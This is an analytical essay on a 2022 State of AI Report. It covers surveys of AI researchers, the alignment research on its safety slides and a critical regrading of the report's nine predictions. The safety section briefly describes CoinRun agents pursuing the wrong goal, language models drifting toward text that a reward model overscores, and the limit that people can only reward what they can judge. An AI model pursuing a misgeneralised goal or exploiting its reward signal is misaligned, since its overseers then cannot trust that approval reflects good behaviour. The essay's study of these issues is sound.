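The slide's other survey covered researchers in natural language processing, the field that produces language models. Over 70% expected AI to cause social change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution this century, and nearly 40% thought it could cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war. According to a note on the slide, these percentages exclude respondents who did not take a side, so the shares of all respondents were lower. The organisers also asked people to guess how their colleagues would answer, so researchers' views can be compared with what their colleagues thought those views were.

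Later surveys give quite different impressions depending on the question. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers, probably the largest number so far. The survey took place in the summer of 2024, before the first reasoning models. According to Tech Brew (2025), 54% saw more benefits than risks in AI, 33% thought the two roughly equal and only 9% saw more risks. The team also asked an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", and sorted the answers by hand. In the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team concluded that researchers mostly worried about things other than existential threat.

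In a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, which 80,000 Hours cites, the median respondent gave at least a 5% chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or a comparable disaster. The two results are compatible, since someone can put the chance of such a disaster at 5% and still name misinformation as the biggest worry because it is already happening. Opinion may have moved since then. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI, a much stronger demand than giving safety research a higher priority.

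### The research on slides 100 to 106

Benaich and Hogarth chose their research topics well. They began with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to make ChatGPT.

Nobody can write down a complete rule for what makes an answer good, but people can usually say which of two answers they prefer. In RLHF, people rank several answers to the same prompt, and developers use the rankings to train a second network, called a reward model. It gives each answer a score, r, and the scores have to predict which answer people will choose:

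P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance that people prefer A is 73%. When they choose B instead, training lowers A's score and raises B's.

The language model then writes new answers, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving too far from the original model, so that the quantity to maximise is:

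r − β · ln(p_new / p_old)

Here p_old and p_new are the probabilities of the answer under the original model and the new one, and β sets the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.1, an answer that has become 20 times more likely loses 0.3 points. Without the penalty, the language model can drift towards strange text that the reward model scores too highly.

Benaich and Hogarth report that OpenAI used 20,000 hours of human feedback and less than 2% of GPT-3's original training computation to turn GPT-3 into the InstructGPT models, which users preferred on average. They add that OpenAI planned to make reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) a core part of aligning AGI. They do not mention the main objection to this approach, that people can only reward what they can judge. If a system proposes a plan too complicated for its supervisors to follow, their approval shows little more than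 that the plan looks good to them. Partly for this reason, developers who still train models on human preferences now also use feedback from other models.

Slide 101 describes a smaller limitation, that a ranking carries much less information than a written comment. Researchers at New York University trained GPT-3 on written feedback instead of rankings, and 100 examples were enough to bring its summaries to about human level.

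The experiment on slide 104 concerns a different problem, in which a system learns the wrong goal even though the reward is correct. Researchers trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player crosses a level full of obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully but ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

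In training, "get the coin" and "get to the end" had always earned the same reward, so the reward could not favour one over the other. The failure appeared only when the coin was no longer at the end of the level. CoinRun's designers can easily fix this by moving the coin around during training, but developers of a more general system may not know which coincidences their training data contains. The experiment clearly shows that skills can carry over to a new situation when the intended goal does not. It is weaker evidence about how often this happens in larger systems, and the word "goal" may overstate what is just a habit of running to the right.

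The remaining slides cover work that has mostly grown since:

- **Red teaming** means attacking a model deliberately to find out how it fails. DeepMind had automated part of this by using one language model to attack another, while Anthropic, in which Hogarth had invested, did it by hand. Testing models for dangerous behaviour has since become a specialism of its own. In 2025 McAleese counted 50 technical staff at the UK's AI Security Institute and 31 at METR, a non-profit that evaluates models.
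- **Mechanistic interpretability** tries to work out what the parts of a network do. Anthropic's researchers had found "induction heads", components that continue a sequence by copying what followed it earlier in the text. Interpretability was one of the three largest areas of technical safety in McAleese's 2025 count, and it now supports startups such as Goodfire.
- **Jiminy Cricket** is a set of 25 text adventure games in which researchers labelled every possible action for how moral it was. A language model with some moral knowledge could then steer game-playing agents away from theft and murder.

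Slide 106 is about Conjecture, which Benaich and Hogarth call the first well-funded startup to focus purely on AGI alignment. Its investors included founders of GitHub, Stripe and FTX, and it assumed that somebody would build AGI within five years, by about 2027. McAleese listed it with 10 technical safety researchers in 2022 and again in 2025. If the second figure is a fresh estimate, Conjecture's research team stayed the same size while the technical safety field doubled.

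## How did the nine predictions turn out, and were they graded fairly?

In the next edition, Benaich graded the 2022 report's nine predictions as five hits, one partial hit and three misses. That is 56% counting only full hits, or 61% counting the partial as half. The score is somewhat generous, and about 50% would be easier to defend. Only one of the five hits clearly meets the conditions on slide 108, although Benaich was too strict about the partial.

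| | Prediction for the next 12 months | Grade | Benaich's evidence in October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | DeepMind trains a multimodal reinforcement learning model with 10 billion parameters, ten times the size of its earlier model Gato | Miss | No published research of this kind |
| 2 | Nvidia announces a strategic relationship with an AGI-focused organisation | Partial | Nvidia invested in several, including Cohere, Inflection AI and Adept |
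| 3 | A developer trains a state-of-the-art language model on ten times Chinchilla's data, "proving data-set scaling vs. parameter scaling" | Hit | GPT-4's reported 13 trillion tokens, against Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion |
| 4 | Generative audio tools attract over 100,000 developers by September 2023 | Hit | ElevenLabs and Resemble.ai each claim over 1 million users |
| 5 | Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon or Microsoft invests over $1 billion in an AGI or open-source AI company | Hit | Microsoft invested a further $10 billion in OpenAI |
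| 6 | A high-profile chip startup shuts down, or sells for under half its latest valuation | Miss | Some valuations fell, but no major closures or cheap sales followed |
| 7 | An elected UK, US or EU politician backs a proposal to regulate AGI labs like biosafety labs | Miss | More calls for regulation, but none of this kind |
| 8 | Investors put over $100 million into dedicated AI alignment organisations | Hit | Anthropic raised "up to $4B" |
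| 9 | A major site for user-generated content (such as Reddit) negotiates a commercial settlement with an AI startup (such as OpenAI) for training on that content | Hit | OpenAI secured a six-year licence for Shutterstock's library |

Benaich was the series' only author by then, so one of the two people who made the predictions also graded them. Perrigo (2023), in *How the AI Landscape Has Shifted Over the Past Year*, reported in TIME that five of the nine had proved accurate, without mentioning who had graded them.

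Benaich and Hogarth write on the official page that each forecast kept "its own threshold, actor, and time condition", and it is fair to hold them to those conditions.

### Did GPT-4 use ten times Chinchilla's data?

Prediction 3 came from DeepMind's work on how to divide a fixed amount of computing power between a larger model and more training text. Earlier research had suggested that a developer with ten times the computing power should make the model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, tested this by training more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They then fitted a formula for the loss, L, which measures how badly a model predicts text:

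L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. The 1.69 is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can predict text exactly. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as it trains on more tokens.

For Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the two terms are 0.052 and 0.251, so lack of data was the much bigger problem. For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, they are 0.083 and 0.163. The total falls from about 1.99 to 1.94 for roughly the same computing power. As expected, Chinchilla beat Gopher on a large range of tests.

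Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best balance between model size and training data in three ways, and each time found that the two should grow at about the same rate. A developer with ten times the computing power should therefore increase both about 3.2-fold. By the same rule, a model trained on ten times Chinchilla's data should also have ten times its parameters. This makes the last clause of prediction 3 odd, because a model built by that rule would not prove the value of data as against parameters.

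GPT-4's reported 13 trillion training tokens are 9.3 times Chinchilla's total, just short of the 14 trillion needed for a tenfold increase. The 13 trillion figure comes from *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (Patel and Wong, 2023), a partly paywalled article whose details leaked online. OpenAI had refused to disclose the model's size or data, as Benaich reported on slide 16 of the 2023 edition. He also acknowledged the uncertainty in his grading, writing "We don't know for sure".

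The prediction could be graded a hit if image training is included. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023), OpenAI used about 2 trillion more tokens to teach GPT-4 to handle images, which would bring the total to 15 trillion. But the leaked token count includes repeated passes over the same text, so the amount of distinct data was smaller than 13 trillion.

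The reported size of GPT-4 is a bigger problem. At 1.8 trillion parameters, it was about 26 times as large as Chinchilla. It used only two of its 16 sub-networks, or "experts", at a time, but at about 111 billion parameters each, those two together were still more than three times Chinchilla's size. GPT-4 had both more data and more parameters than Chinchilla, so its success cannot show which mattered more.

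A much better example came in April 2024, six months after the deadline, when Meta (2024) released a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters, the same number as Chinchilla. Meta trained it on over 15 trillion tokens, almost 11 times as many as Chinchilla. It also trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the same data, although under the Chinchilla recipe a model that size would need only about 200 billion tokens. Both models were still improving when training ended. But neither was the best language model in the world, and Meta had also improved the quality of its data, so even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of quantity.

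In July 2024 Meta released a version with 405 billion parameters, trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes it as close to the state of the art and about the best size for Meta's computing budget. Meta deliberately trained the smaller models for much longer than would be best by that measure. A larger model can reach the same quality with less training, but a smaller one costs less to run.

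This has become normal practice. Chinchilla used 20 tokens per parameter. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) covers 257 models and reports a median of about 210 tokens per parameter for conventional models with 10 to 100 billion parameters, and 1,040 for those with 1 to 10 billion. Benaich and Hogarth were right that developers would use far more data, but their prediction left out the main reason, which was the cost of running models.

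### The other doubtful hits

Prediction 4 was about developers, but Benaich's evidence is a number of users, and he gives no count of developers. Grading it a hit was probably still right. If one in ten of ElevenLabs' million users were developers, that company alone would have reached 100,000. This is plausible because ElevenLabs also sold programmers access to its voices for use in their own software.

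Prediction 8 depends on whether Anthropic was a "dedicated AI alignment organisation". In the 2022 deck, Benaich and Hogarth implied that it was not. They called Conjecture the first well-funded startup devoted purely to alignment, although Anthropic was older and far better funded. Slide 106 mentions Anthropic separately, as an example of AGI labs that were taking alignment more seriously.

The same deck counts Anthropic's fundraising as safety funding, so Benaich did not invent a new definition to grade this prediction as a hit. But that definition made the prediction very easy to meet, since Anthropic's April 2022 round alone had been nearly six times the threshold. The British government's £100 million for its AI taskforce might have been better evidence because the unit existed for safety research, although the money was a public budget rather than an investment and covered more than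 alignment.

Shutterstock, the evidence for prediction 9, sells licences for images that photographers and artists upload. Its users do generate the content in that sense, but they upload it to sell it, and Shutterstock was already in the licensing business. The example of Reddit suggests that Benaich and Hogarth had in mind a site where people post for other reasons, and where nobody had expected the posts to be sold to AI companies.

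Reddit made such deals soon afterwards. In February 2024 it disclosed that it had signed data licences worth $203 million, and Google was reportedly paying it about $60 million a year. It reached an agreement with OpenAI in May 2024. The prediction had given Google and OpenAI as its examples, but the deals with both were not in place until seven months after its deadline.

### Were the other grades too strict?

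Benaich gave prediction 2 a partial because Nvidia had invested in many AGI-focused organisations "instead of one". That is a strange reason to take off half a point, since the prediction required only one relationship. A better objection would be that a small stake in a startup is not necessarily a strategic relationship. But Nvidia was also the main supplier of these companies' chips, so a hit seems fair.

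Prediction 5 is the only undisputed hit. Microsoft announced its investment in OpenAI in January 2023. The $10 billion figure comes from press reports, but Microsoft called the deal "multibillion-dollar". The prediction was not very daring, because Microsoft had already invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019.

Prediction 1 was correctly graded a miss, but it came closer to being right than Benaich's evidence suggests. In July 2023 Google DeepMind, formed by merging DeepMind and Google Brain, presented RT-2, which turns camera images and written instructions into robot actions. Its versions had 12 billion and 55 billion parameters. RT-2 learned from recorded demonstrations instead of reinforcement learning, but Benaich and Hogarth note on slide 9 that Gato hadn't used reinforcement learning either.

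Prediction 6 nearly came true within weeks, when the chip startup Mythic reportedly ran out of money in November 2022. Mythic found new investors the following March. Then in July 2024, nine months after the deadline, the Japanese company SoftBank bought the British chip designer Graphcore. Semafor's *SoftBank acquires UK chipmaker Graphcore as it pushes into AI* (2024) gives a reported price of just over $600 million. That is about 22% of the $2.77 billion at which investors valued Graphcore in its last funding round in 2020, according to SiliconANGLE (2024), and far below the prediction's 50% limit. SoftBank never confirmed the price, but Sifted's *Graphcore acquired by SoftBank after months of speculation* (2024) cites sources who said it was less than the nearly $700 million that investors had put in.

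Prediction 7 refers to the graded safety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous microbes. In June 2023 Lucy Powell, a Labour member of the British Parliament, suggested licensing AI developers in a similar way to medicines and nuclear power. In September the US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing system for companies that build the most advanced models. Both ideas are related to biosafety rules but not the same as them. There seems to have been no clear case since, so the prediction still counts as a miss.

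### A strict and a lenient total

The State of AI Report's accuracy page defines a partial as a prediction that got the direction right but missed a specific condition, for example because the wrong actor was involved or the outcome fell just short of a threshold. That definition fits several of the four doubtful hits. The strict column below applies it to all four, while in the lenient column every prediction gets the benefit of the doubt.

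| Prediction | Benaich | Strict | Lenient | Most defensible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. DeepMind model | Miss | Miss | Partial | Miss |
| 2. Nvidia relationship | Partial | Partial | Hit | Hit |
| 3. Ten times the data | Hit | Partial | Hit | Partial |
| 4. Audio developers | Hit | Partial | Hit | Hit |
| 5. Billion-dollar investment | Hit | Hit | Hit | Hit |
| 6. Chip startup | Miss | Miss | Miss | Miss |
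| 7. Biosafety rules | Miss | Miss | Partial | Miss |
| 8. Alignment funding | Hit | Partial | Hit | Partial |
| 9. User-generated content | Hit | Partial | Hit | Partial |
| Full hits only | 56% | 11% | 67% | 33% |
| With half credit | 61% | 39% | 78% | 50% |

### Did the record change afterwards?

On the accuracy page, Benaich promises that "verdicts are never quietly revised" and that he never edits the original wording. The verdicts on the 2022 predictions are the same as in 2023, but one page gives different evidence for prediction 8. The 2023 edition cited Amazon's investment of up to $4 billion in Anthropic, and the full scorecard, State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027*, still does. State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right*, a web page from 2026, instead cites Anthropic's $450 million round of May 2023.

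Both amounts are far above $100 million and both deals fell within the year, so the change doesn't affect the grade. The smaller round may be the better evidence, because Anthropic had raised the whole sum, while Amazon had committed only part of its $4 billion at first. But the page doesn't mention the substitution, and the objection that Anthropic was not a dedicated alignment organisation applies to both deals.

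A change to one of the 2023 predictions is more serious. The original prediction was that a large AI company would *acquire* a maker of chips for running AI models. According to a note on the scorecard, the 2024 edition broadened this to "acquires or builds", and Benaich then graded it a hit. He deserves credit for disclosing the change, but it contradicts the promise about wording.

### The grading of the 2021 predictions

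Benaich and Hogarth had been just as generous in the 2022 report, where they gave themselves four hits out of eight for the previous year. One hit was a prediction that small hybrid image classifiers would match the best existing model, CoAtNet-7, with ten times fewer parameters. CoAtNet-7 had 2.44 billion parameters and an accuracy of 90.88%. The model they cite, Google's MaxViT, had 475 million parameters, only about five times fewer, and an accuracy of 89.53%. It failed both conditions, although they acknowledged the lower accuracy by writing "almost matched" on the slide.

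Another prediction graded as a hit was that reinforcement learning agents with transformers, the type of network behind most language models, would beat humans in "large and rich games". The evidence was Gato, which "makes progress in this direction", and a system that played old Atari games. If these two hits were regraded as partials, the score for 2021 would fall from 50% to 38%.

Slide 10 also revisits six older predictions under the heading "better late than never!" and marks five of them as correct. The scorecard still lists five of the six as misses, which is the right way to grade predictions that came true late. The Graphcore and Reddit predictions deserve no extra credit either.

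Metaculus' *How many State of AI Report 2021 predictions will be judged true* (2021), a question on a public forecasting site, drew 30 forecasters. They had to predict how the report's authors would grade the predictions, so a good forecast had to account for lenient grading as well as for what would happen.

### The record through 2026

By the 2026 edition, Benaich and his co-authors had graded 69 predictions, with 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses. The predictions scored 48% counting only hits, or 57% with half credit for partials. The 2022 predictions did slightly better than average. Replacing Benaich's 2022 grades with the most defensible ones above would lower the long-run score by only about one and a half percentage points.

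There are signs of the same leniency in other years, where it would matter more. Benaich marked as correct the 2023 prediction that an AI-generated song would reach the top ten of the main American chart or Spotify's list of top hits. His evidence was a song that had come out before the prediction and another that reached number 27 in Germany. The 2020 prediction of the "first 10 trillion parameter model" was marked correct because Microsoft had demonstrated that its software could train models of that size.

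The grading seems to have become stricter since. Of the ten predictions from 2025, only two were hits and five were partials, compared with eight partials among the previous 59. That was the lowest share of full hits of any year, although DeepLearning.AI had written in *The Year AI Went Industrial* that most of the ten "seem like matters of course". The difficulty of such predictions is evidently hard to judge in advance.

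### Why the score can't show forecasting skill

Benaich argues on the accuracy page that a coin flip is the wrong comparison because most of the predictions concern unlikely events. That is reasonable, but nobody recorded how unlikely the events were. If each of the nine had a 20% chance of happening, somebody choosing such events at random would get five or more hits only about 2% of the time, and Benaich's score would be impressive. If each had a 50% chance, they would get five or more hits half the time. The grading also affects the comparison, because the most defensible column has three full hits, and the chance of getting three or more with 20% events is 26%.

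These calculations also assume that the events were independent, which they were not. ChatGPT set off a rush of investment in AI companies that helped at least predictions 2, 5 and 8 come true. Even if the events had been independent, five hits out of nine would be compatible with a long-run success rate anywhere between about 21% and 86%.

Calibration is different from skill. A forecaster is well calibrated if events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Calibration and accuracy are usually checked together with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if not), where lower is better. If the prediction graded as partial counts as a failure, a forecaster who had given all nine predictions a 55% chance would score 0.25 and look well calibrated, while one who had given them all 90% would score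 0.37 and look badly overconfident. Slide 108 has no probabilities, so it would look the same for both forecasters.

Other forecasters publish probabilities with their predictions. *Rating my AI Predictions* grades a similarly short list from March 2023, which gave a 90% chance that there would be no public AI product designed to make purchases by the end of the year. These probabilities allowed the list to be given a Brier score, 0.16, but the calibration graph has only seven predictions, so this list, too, is weak evidence of long-run ability.

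Larger sets of probabilities can reveal specific biases. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* found no overall bias in the forecasts, but the forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power. Benaich now lets readers vote on the open predictions for 2027. If he published his own probabilities beside their votes, he could at least compare the two in later editions.
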